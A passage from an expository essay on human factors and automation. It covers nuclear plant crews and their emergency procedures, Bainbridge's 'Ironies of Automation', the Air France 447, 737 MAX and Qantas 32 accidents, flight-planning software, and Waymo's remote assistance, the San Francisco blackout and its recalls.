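The second plant's crews restored feedwater by an unusual route, then returned to their earlier procedure, which assumed the normal route. One of its steps was to close the valves that the feedwater was now flowing through. All eight crews that worked through the procedure left the valves open. The background document for the procedures had already warned that this kind of conflict could arise and that operators would need to use their judgement.

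A later step required injection if the reactor pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. Seven crews reached this step with the pressure below that limit, and all seven decided not to inject because they reasoned that their own cooling had lowered the pressure. Five were right, but the other two also had a leaking relief valve and needed the injection. One of them started it later, on a different criterion. The other had not found the leak when the exercise ended. That crew was unusual because three of its four members knew the scenario and left the supervisor to work it out alone.

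So the crews' judgement was right in five of the seven cases, and following the step would have been right in two. This does not show which policy is safer, because the errors have different consequences. Unneeded injection could interrupt the feedwater again, while an untreated leak slowly drains the reactor. One other crew followed a written criterion for injection exactly, although there was no leak.

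Because one crew in each scenario did clearly worse than the rest, Roth and colleagues conclude that about 10 percent of crews had difficulty finding the source of the problem. The figure is higher under a stricter count, in which three of 11 crews at the first plant never fully explained the leak into the low-pressure system and three of eight missed the leaking relief valve. The procedures contained later steps that would have protected the core even if the crew never understood the fault, so neither figure is the chance of core damage.

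### What the procedures are for

The researchers set out three ways to interpret these results. The first is that procedures should give detailed guidance for every contingency, so each gap is a defect to correct. Some of the gaps were correctable. One crew found a step with faulty wording that would have sent them to the procedure for a broken steam generator tube when they had no sign of one, and the plant later fixed it. The instruction to find and isolate the leak could also have included more guidance. A newer edition of the industry's guidelines added a route to the special leak procedure, a route the first plant had lacked. But the second plant already had such a route, and eight of nine crews could not use it because six reached the step before the radiation appeared and two had transferred to another procedure before reaching it. Procedure writers can repeat the check later, but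 they cannot easily test every order in which symptoms might appear and crews might reach the steps.

A second view is that the procedures exist to prevent core damage and need not handle every fault well, so crews should follow them even when the result is slow or clumsy. This view has some force, because Roth and her colleagues accept that crews following the procedures by rote would eventually have reached steps that prevented severe damage. They object that the plant would have deteriorated a good deal first, with a large loss of reactor water in one emergency and a vessel level below 40 percent in the other.

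Crews sometimes couldn't follow the procedures by rote, although the view assumes they can. At one step, they had to say whether the pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing". The step was meant to detect a broken steam generator, and crews were trained to count a fall in pressure as stable if they had caused it themselves. Across the two plants, 12 crews had falling pressure at this step, and nine of them answered that it was stable. Their answer looks wrong, but they gave it because they knew the purpose of the step.

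Understanding also helped crews stay on the prescribed path. In the feedwater emergencies, three of twenty crews missed a transfer to another procedure. All three noticed within two steps, when they came to an action that made no sense for their plant, and went back.

The researchers favour a third view, that nobody can write procedures for every situation and crews must be able to fill the gaps. Their data show that gaps can arise and that most crews can deal with them. The data don't show how often gaps arise in real emergencies, because the researchers built the scenarios to contain them. The study also had no control group of crews told to follow every step literally, so it cannot measure how much the crews' judgement improved the outcome. The crews knew they were in a simulator and nobody was grading them, which may have made them bolder than they would be in a real plant. Roth and her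 colleagues admit that the results alone do not decide between the three views, and they rely partly on real incidents and on studies of photocopier users and repair technicians by Suchman and by Roth's own earlier team.

### Whether crews' own decisions help

Later experiments at the Halden laboratory in Norway came closer to measuring the value of these decisions. Massaiu reviews three, all run on a full control room simulator. In the first, 14 Swedish crews faced a broken steam generator tube without the usual radiation signals, as at Palo Verde. Nine crews entered the right procedure although its formal entry condition had not been met. Some observers attributed this to a relaxed Swedish attitude to procedures.

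The second experiment therefore used five crews from three plants in the United States, where operators have a reputation for following procedures strictly. These crews also made their own decisions, but they varied widely, even within one plant. When the emergency procedures did not cover a leak, three crews tried to find and isolate it and two did not. One crew searched back and forth through the procedures for a line that would justify switching off some heaters that were counteracting the crew's actions, while other crews simply switched them off.

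The two stricter crews also did worse in a loss of feedwater. They relied on high-pressure injection for 118 and 137 minutes, against 57 to 96 minutes for the other three, and both cooled the reactor so much that they put the vessel at risk. These results are weaker evidence against strict adherence than they appear, because the researchers designed the scenarios so that literal compliance would cause trouble. Massaiu also notes that less proficient crews often fall back on following steps mechanically when a situation overwhelms them, so strictness may have been partly a result of the crews' difficulties and not only a cause.

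In the third experiment, researchers counted every intentional action that six Swedish crews took without direction from the current procedure step, and judged its effect on safety. About 60 percent of these actions helped. Crews that performed better overall departed from the procedures no more often than the others, but more of their departures succeeded. The researchers traced the poor decisions to gaps in engineering knowledge and to unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in unusual accidents. Simulator training usually covers only the first hour or so after a fault, when the procedures are most detailed.

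A success rate of 60 percent does not fully support either side. Operators who improvise will sometimes make matters worse, and Edward Frederick, who was on duty at Three Mile Island, later argued that nobody should face a situation that an engineer had not analysed first. Yet the crews in these experiments were already in such situations, where following the procedure was also risky. The more useful finding is that the quality of improvised decisions depends on operators' knowledge of the plant, which training can improve.

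### Procedures on a screen

Automatic diagnosis is another remedy for some of these failures. The reactor design that AREVA NP and EDF describe has a system that continuously monitors the plant and identifies the strategy that suits its current state. If the state changes, an alarm sounds and the system displays a new strategy. Operators can open a page that shows the logic and the path that led to that strategy. Such a system could have detected the radiation that appeared after crews had passed the step about it. It would still work only if its designers had chosen the right readings and written a suitable strategy.

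Simpler systems put the existing procedures on a screen and keep track of the operator's place in them. In 1995 the NRC's *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)* reported a trial with eight pairs of licensed operators at a scaled-down reactor facility in North Carolina. Each pair handled one simulated accident with paper procedures and another with the computer. With the computer, they were slower to start the procedures but made about half as many errors, even though they had practised with it only briefly. In normal operation, the computer made no difference to speed or errors.

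The trial that found half as many errors with the computer counted any departure from a set sequence of steps as an error, including looking ahead at later steps. Several operators said the computer did not let them skip ahead as paper did, so some of the reduction may have come simply from making such departures impossible. By the trial's definition, Crew 9's technical advisor and supervisors were making an error when they read through both procedures to find a way out of the loop.

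## What people face when automation reaches its limits

Operators still run the plant when a computer only displays procedures, but an autopilot or process controller does the running itself and leaves people little to do until it meets a situation it cannot handle. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that this arrangement makes people worse at the work it leaves to them.

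### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks operators are slow and unreliable, and so automates as much as possible. But the designer can only automate tasks that somebody knows how to specify. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks, often with little support for doing them. The designer's own mistakes also stay in the system, and Bainbridge counts these as a major source of operating problems.

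One task left to people is taking over when the automation fails. In studies of process operators changing a plant's output, experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to the new level, while beginners overshot the target and the output swung back and forth around it. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may handle the plant like a beginner. If the output then starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was too large. Having to take over probably means the plant is already behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

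Knowledge fades in a similar way. An operator who has to invent a response must know how the process behaves, and Bainbridge thought people learned this mainly by controlling the process and seeing the results. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack their skills.

The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. In manually controlled plants, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They built up predictions and provisional decisions that they could not have formed from a glance at the gauges. An operator who has to take over without warning has none of this, and must either act on very little information or spend time finding out more.

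The other task left to people is watching the automation, which is harder than it looks. Experiments on vigilance found that even motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can do the watching, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Some plants made operators log the readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, even an attentive operator cannot check its work and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

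Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people's sense of their work. Running the process manually would also have kept the operators in practice.

She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. Simulators help, but they cannot reproduce unknown faults, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

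Bainbridge's short paper is based on reasoning from scattered studies, and it does not measure how quickly skills fade or how many accidents result. Bainbridge supported automation in some situations. She thought that failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, and that a plant should shut itself down where this is simple and cheap. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to training, procedures and design. Engineers use all three to reduce variation in what people do, but few of these measures would work without that variation.

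### How a handover goes wrong

Bainbridge noticed that a controller can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at a constant level. The plant draws off 50 litres a minute, and the inlet valve can supply up to 100. The tank springs a leak that grows by one litre a minute every minute. The controller keeps opening the valve to compensate, and the level stays constant for 50 minutes. Then the valve is fully open and the level starts to drop. Ten minutes later the tank has lost 50 litres, and after another ten it has lost 200 in total.

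An operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong for 50 minutes, then takes over a tank with a serious leak and no spare inflow. Watching the valve could reveal the trouble almost at once. Bainbridge proposed that automation should monitor unusual movements of this kind and fail obviously, unlike people, whose gradual decline under strain engineers often admire.

Automation can also confuse people when nothing has broken. Suppose a car with adaptive cruise control slows down behind a lorry. When the driver turns onto a slip road, the sensor no longer detects the lorry, and the car accelerates towards the motorway speed the driver set half an hour earlier. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots of automated aircraft, used the term "automation surprises" for events like this, in which automation does something its users did not expect or fails to do something they did expect.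 They traced many of these surprises to modes, which are settings that make the same machine follow different rules. When a machine can change mode by itself, its users have more to keep track of but less reason to check it.

Feary's *A Toolset for Supporting Iterative Human-Automation Interaction in Design* describes accidents in which the automation worked as designed but still surprised well-trained operators. Feary blames the specification, which may cover too few situations or present the automation's behaviour badly. The cruise control has both faults. Its designers could have made it check for a slip road or display the speed it was about to resume.

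Handovers also tend to come at bad times. An autopilot disconnects when its sensors disagree or the aircraft nears a limit, so the pilot rarely takes over in calm conditions with all the instruments working. The same fault may set off several alarms, because each system that depends on the failed part triggers its own.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. According to AeroSafety World (2012), the aircraft went from cruise into the ocean within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board.

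According to the French investigators' *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the airspeed readings on Air France 447 became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode called alternate law. Computers prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft in the normal mode, but not in alternate law. One of the co-pilots then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning the air no longer flowed smoothly enough over the wings to hold it up.

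An A330 can still fly without airspeed readings, and valid readings returned within about a minute. The crew never began the procedure for this situation, which was to set a known nose angle and engine power. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) cites the BEA's finding that the failure messages appeared one after another and did not help the crew diagnose the blocked probes or connect them with the procedure.

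The stall warning made things harder. It sounded for almost a minute, then stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the data became valid again and the warning came back.

Bainbridge's argument fits this accident well. The pilots had to take control without warning, at night, in a mode they rarely flew, and they had not practised flying by hand at high altitude. But other crews had lost their airspeed readings in much the same way on similar aircraft and flown on safely, so the abrupt handover made the accident possible but not likely.

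### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In the 737 MAX accidents, Boeing relied on pilots to correct an automatic system and misjudged how they would respond. Larger engines made the MAX tend to pitch up when its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. During manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down whenever either of two sensors measured too high an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

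Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Its engineers tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, and concluded that pilots would quickly recognise the problem from the turning trim wheel, the heavy controls and the dropping nose. They expected the pilots to then follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which involved switching off the electric motor and adjusting the stabiliser by hand. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

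The simulator test did not simulate what might cause MCAS to activate. A faulty angle sensor, for example, also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the test had to deal with the moving stabiliser but none of these warnings.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push but did not fully correct the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Another crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. Their captain switched off the stabiliser motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through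 three checklists and flew on to their destination.

After the accident, the US regulator told MAX crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure if MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down, and to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, the same fault occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew discussed the switches and apparently turned them off after MCAS pushed the nose down a second time. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. The flight recorder showed signs that the switches were on again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

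A script was available, the regulator had drawn attention to it, and the crew seem to have used part of it. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Its chairman stressed that the NTSB had not analysed the pilots' actions in the two accidents, but the Indonesian investigators did so for Lion Air. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* describes their finding that the crew largely did not know about MCAS. The investigators also criticised the crew's flying, use of checklists and communication, and the accident archive BAAA reproduces their remark that the same weaknesses had appeared in training.

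Pilots who know a procedure may still fail to think of it. Woods and Cook call this inert knowledge, which people can use where they learned it but do not recall in other settings. A pilot who learns to recognise a runaway stabiliser in a quiet simulator may not recognise it when the control column is rattling and two other alerts are active. The NTSB therefore asked for safety assessments to include every alert that a fault could produce, and for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

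This case is hard to classify as either anticipated or unanticipated. Boeing had anticipated the hazard, had a procedure for it and had tested pilots on it, but had not anticipated how it would appear to pilots in the cockpit.

### Qantas 32

A long list of alerts can use up a crew's time even when every alert is correct. On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst a few minutes after leaving Singapore. It was a common-cause event, because fragments tore through the wing and cut wiring and pipes that served many systems. The cockpit display listed dozens of faults, each with its own steps. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation found that the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through them.

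The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later described losing track of the failures and asking what still worked. This made the problem smaller, since a pilot needs only some fuel, engine power, control and braking to land, and can check each without understanding all the damage. The crew also tested how the aircraft handled before committing to an approach. When the landing-distance software failed to produce a result, they checked the data they had entered and got one that left about 100 metres of runway to spare. They landed with all 469 people on board unhurt.

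The question helped, but so did having five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual two. The aircraft also stayed flyable for nearly two hours, compared with the three and a half minutes the crew of flight 1549 had.

Some evidence from simulators suggests that crews differ in how they manage several problems together. Woods and Cook describe a study by Fischer, Orasanu and Montalvo in which the better crews noticed how the problems affected one another and prepared for what came next. Weaker crews solved one problem at the expense of another and were more likely to run out of time. Each problem had a written procedure, so the crews differed in work that no procedure covered.

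### Bad advice from good software

Automation can also reach its limits and keep giving advice, but poor advice, instead of handing the task over. Engineers call a system brittle if it performs well inside its design limits and fails abruptly just outside them. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested how people deal with brittle software.

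In one study, 30 airline pilots each considered the same four flights that had run into bad weather and decided whether to change route. A computer showed them the weather and calculated time and fuel for any route they considered. Ten pilots, chosen at random, sketched all their own routes. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as each case began, and they could still use the other tools.

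The software treated weather forecasts as certain. This did little harm in three of the cases, but in Case 3 it led the software to recommend a route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge. The table shows how many pilots in each group chose the software's route or, in Cases 2 and 4, passed the storm on the side it favoured.

| Case | Software's suggestion | Sketching only | Advice on request | Automatic advice |
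|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Efficient route close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | North, with better winds | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | East, between two severe storms | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | North, slightly quicker | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The advice helped in Case 2. Four of the pilots who sketched their own routes went south into a headwind, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer, and three of the group had never looked at the winds. In Case 3, the same kind of advice led pilots towards danger. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an earlier account by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan.

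That description is accurate, but it is based on a difference between four pilots and one. If the two designs had the same effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about three times in ten. Case 1 provides stronger evidence that advice changes decisions, because its gap between two pilots and nine is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, every route chosen in that case was reasonable.

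Layton and colleagues think that excessive trust in the computer explains little about the pilots' choices. In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots who received automatic advice worked out alternatives in detail, compared with five of those who only sketched. Several drew the better western route, saw moderate turbulence near its end, rejected it for that reason alone and went back to the computer's suggestion. They did not consider how wrong the forecast might be along the eastern route. One of them later said the western route was better.

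Case 1 helps explain how this happens. Pilots who sketched had to pick each leg of the route, so they zoomed in on the map. They saw that one possible leg passed close to the forecast storm, which made them wonder what would happen if the storm moved. Pilots who received a finished route usually checked it on the national map, where it looked fine. The researchers admit making the same mistake. They had predicted that automatic advice would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not noticed that Case 1 would show this.

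Making people do the work themselves does not fully solve the problem. One pilot who only sketched routes chose the dangerous eastern one unaided, and another drew a detour around the whole storm that used 24 percent more fuel than the western route. The researchers suggest that the computer should offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot must compare them. A follow-up, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, discussed both groups and warned that poor advice early in a decision can strongly influence the outcome.

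### Routine gains against rare losses

Whether such software is worth having depends on how often situations like Case 3 occur. Suppose, as an illustration, that 990 flights out of 1,000 resemble Case 2 and ten resemble Case 3, and that all pilots behave like those in the experiment. Compared with sketching alone, automatic advice would save about 53 hours of flying and lead three more pilots to fly between the storms. An airline that looked only at its fuel and punctuality records would miss the added risk and consider the software a clear success.

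Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for this trade-off in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked automation by how much of the work it did, from gathering information through interpreting it to choosing and carrying out an action. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also tended to make people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These losses seemed greatest once automation moved from interpreting information to choosing what to do, as the flight-planning software did when it proposed a route.

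Automation does not always improve routine performance. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer support made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the trade-off applied to complex workplaces. Many of the experiments behind it used simplified tasks, often with students. When Jamieson and Skraaning studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator, they did not find the predicted pattern. Professional operators have years of plant knowledge, teammates and several sources of information, any of which might protect them when automation fails. Onnasch and her co-authors replied that the study had not properly tested their claim. Part of the dispute is over what counts as an automation failure.

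A laboratory task may exaggerate the losses because its participants have little else to rely on. But a study of only a few crews that finds no difference is weak evidence of safety, and Air France 447 shows that professional training does not always protect a crew. The meta-analysis gives designers good reason to expect a trade-off and look for it, though it cannot be used to predict how large the trade-off will be in a particular control room.

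Researchers now have the same concern about autonomous ships, which people on shore supervise and sometimes steer. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of these ships and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. This finding comes from analyses of how such ships would operate, so it shows where researchers expect trouble and doesn't give an accident rate.

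The review distinguishes two kinds of standby operator. One follows the navigation data and decides whether to take over, while the other waits until the ship signals that it needs help. Bainbridge's argument implies that the operator who waits should have more trouble, because they start without knowing what the ship has been doing. Zhang and colleagues propose software that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts how much it explains, to prevent overload and speed up the takeover. Such software would need testing in handovers where its estimate is wrong, because a display that changes by itself could also cause automation surprise.

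## Driverless taxis and the call for remote help

People on shore may have to steer an autonomous ship when its software cannot handle a situation. Waymo, the leading driverless taxi company in the United States, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. When a car's software cannot reliably decide what to do, a person in a remote centre advises it but does not drive. The car therefore needs a safe fallback while it waits for advice and in case none comes.

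### From driving on to waiting for retrieval

Suppose one of these taxis turns into a street where a lorry has spilled gravel. The software first looks for a way to continue, such as passing on the other side. If no option seems safe enough, it sends a question to a remote agent, who looks at the scene and might reply that the left-hand side is clear. Until the reply arrives, the car stands still, or pulls over if there is room. If the advice doesn't solve the problem, someone has to go and move the car. A fallback is what an automated system does when it cannot continue, and each fallback here is slower than the one before.

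Senator Markey's office (2026), which questioned seven American companies about their remote staff, says these workers give the software approvals or clarifications in difficult or confusing situations. Waymo's agents do not directly control the car, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The software can ignore advice that conflicts with its safety rules, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo's Fully Autonomous Vehicles Have Fleet Response Agents in the Philippines* (2026) explains. A special team based in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. Only this team can make a stopped vehicle move, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. If a taxi is blocking a fire engine, an ordinary agent therefore cannot drive the taxi out of the way.

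Leaving the driving to the car has a clear advantage, because a remote driver would depend on a connection that can lag or drop, and about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. But Bainbridge's argument about standby operators applies fully to these agents, who answer questions about journeys they have not been following. Waymo compares its agents to airline ground staff. Critics quoted by CleanTechnica reply that ground staff do not make split-second decisions about pedestrians and cyclists. Senator Markey's office also found large differences between companies in staff qualifications and response times.

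In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, which is enough only if few cars need help at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car would sometimes also request confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to go. The company had added these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

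This time so many cars reached dark signals within a short period that their requests arrived faster than the agents could answer them. Cars waiting for a reply held up traffic on streets that were already jammed. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s summary of a hearing the city's supervisors held on 2 March 2026, more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Firefighters and other emergency crews moved at least two of the cars. Stalled taxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

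Emergency crews can phone a Waymo hotline when a car is in their way, but the surge in requests slowed the hotline too. City officials complained that one response took almost an hour. The blackout was thus a common-cause event that affected every fallback in the chain. It increased the cars' uncertainty, delayed the remote advice, and held up the people who could have had the cars removed.

The two accounts agree on the main facts but differ in emphasis. Within days of the event, Waymo emphasised that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. It attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and mentioned delays only "in some cases", without saying how many cars stalled. The summary of the hearing lists stalled cars and blocked emergency crews but omits the 7,000 crossings. If both counts are right, there was roughly one stall for every five signals crossed. This ratio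 is only a rough guide, because some cars may have been stuck in traffic and others may have stalled more than once. Waymo's whole national fleet was only about 3,000 cars at the time.

At the hearing, Waymo apologised and accepted that the city relied too much on emergency crews to move the company's cars. Its representatives would not say how many remote staff it had for each car in service. They also would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic, so nobody outside the company can judge how much of the gridlock the taxis caused.

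### How a small team falls behind

A simplified example with invented figures shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. A company has 1,000 cars on the road and 20 remote agents, each of whom can clear one request a minute. On a normal day, each moving car sends a request once every ten hours, so the agents receive about 1.7 requests a minute (1,000 / 600). Together they can clear 20 a minute, so they are idle more than 90 percent of the time, and a manager might well conclude that the team is too big.

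In a blackout, each moving car requests help once every ten minutes. At first, the fleet of 1,000 cars sends 100 requests a minute and the agents clear 20, so the queue grows by 80 cars a minute. Growth then slows because waiting cars send no further requests. The queue stops growing when 200 cars are still moving, because they send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the agents can clear. The other 800 cars are then waiting, and each waits 800 / 20 = 40 minutes for an answer. About half of the fleet is waiting after ten minutes, and about three quarters after half an hour.

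The same reasoning shows how much various remedies would help.

| Change | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Wait for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 40 minutes |
| Half as many requests from each moving car | 400 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| Twice as many agents | 400 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Five times as many agents | 1,000 | About none | About none |

Another remedy is to take cars off the road. If the company parks 800 cars at the start of the blackout, the other 200 send about as many requests as the agents can handle. No fewer cars are moving than if all 1,000 had stayed in service, and the 800 idle ones stand at the kerb instead of in traffic lanes. In this example an early pause barely reduces service, although it would look drastic to a manager who still saw most of the fleet moving.

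Waymo has not published how often its cars request help, so the example can't be used to reconstruct what happened in San Francisco. It leaves out cars that stop needing help while they wait, which would shorten the queue. It also leaves out the traffic jams that waiting cars cause, which could lead other cars to request help and lengthen the queue.

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross junctions with dark signals more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and started ranking problems by urgency. The software change should help in the next blackout, but an earthquake or a flood could lead just as many cars to request help for some other reason. With fewer checks, agents will also catch fewer of the junctions where a car does need help.

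### What California now requires

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Some took effect immediately, and others were to be phased in. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits by electronic message, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The rules also set licence and training standards for remote staff.

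These requirements address much of what went wrong for the ambulance and the fire crews. They do less about the queue for remote help, since the California DMV's announcement includes no minimum number of agents and no limit on how long a car may wait for its own company's advice. A fast answer on the hotline helps only if somebody can then move the car. A company can direct a car to leave an emergency zone within two minutes, but a stuck car will stay there.

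### Repair after each surprise

Waymo's recalls follow the same pattern as its response to the blackout. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if it has already sent out a software update to fix the defect. Waymo filed five recalls involving unusual situations between December 2025 and November 2026.

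| Filed | What the cars did | Vehicles | Repair at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software, installed in November |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software, installed in June |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None yet, cars kept off freeways |
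| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | New software, installed by 6 November |

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives a count of 4,488 for the November recalls, taken from the recall documents. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* instead repeats the count of 3,871 from the July filing. The July filing covered only fifth-generation cars that could use freeways without a driver, while the November recalls cover the fifth and sixth generations.

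American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped, but some then drove on while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The software had long contained a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting taxi was in the bus's way, and the taxi drove on to clear the path. The rules to stop for a school bus and to avoid holding it up each made sense alone, as did the two nuclear procedures that sent Crew 9 round in a loop.

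The repair made the cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault, and it updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had worked. Most of the violations it is looking into happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The update may have failed, or the cars may also pass school buses for reasons it did not address.

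In the flooded-road case, on 20 April 2026, an empty taxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross but responded too weakly, slowing down instead of stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep cars away from fast roads likely to flood. These measures made such encounters rarer but did not change how a car would respond, so a car that met an unforecast flood could still have driven in. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still working on a final repair.

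### From construction zones to a freeway ban

Waymo had to fix how its taxis handled construction zones more than once. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway.

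Waymo restricted freeway driving again and wrote new software, which it installed between 16 and 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave those zones more weight against other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, which is useful because the software does not have to be certain. Waymo also took steps to keep cars out of planned construction zones and gave remote agents more ways to help a car that had entered one. The taxis began returning to freeways on 25 June.

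Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 6 November, the company sent another update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more taxis drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. Waymo says none of these 11 entries led to a collision or an injury.

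The dates are unclear. In the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles dates an entry by three taxis to 5 November. If these were the same three cars, they entered before the update rather than after it. The recall documents date the entry to 9 November, and Rivers also reports that the cars entered a construction zone one day before another incident that worried the regulator.

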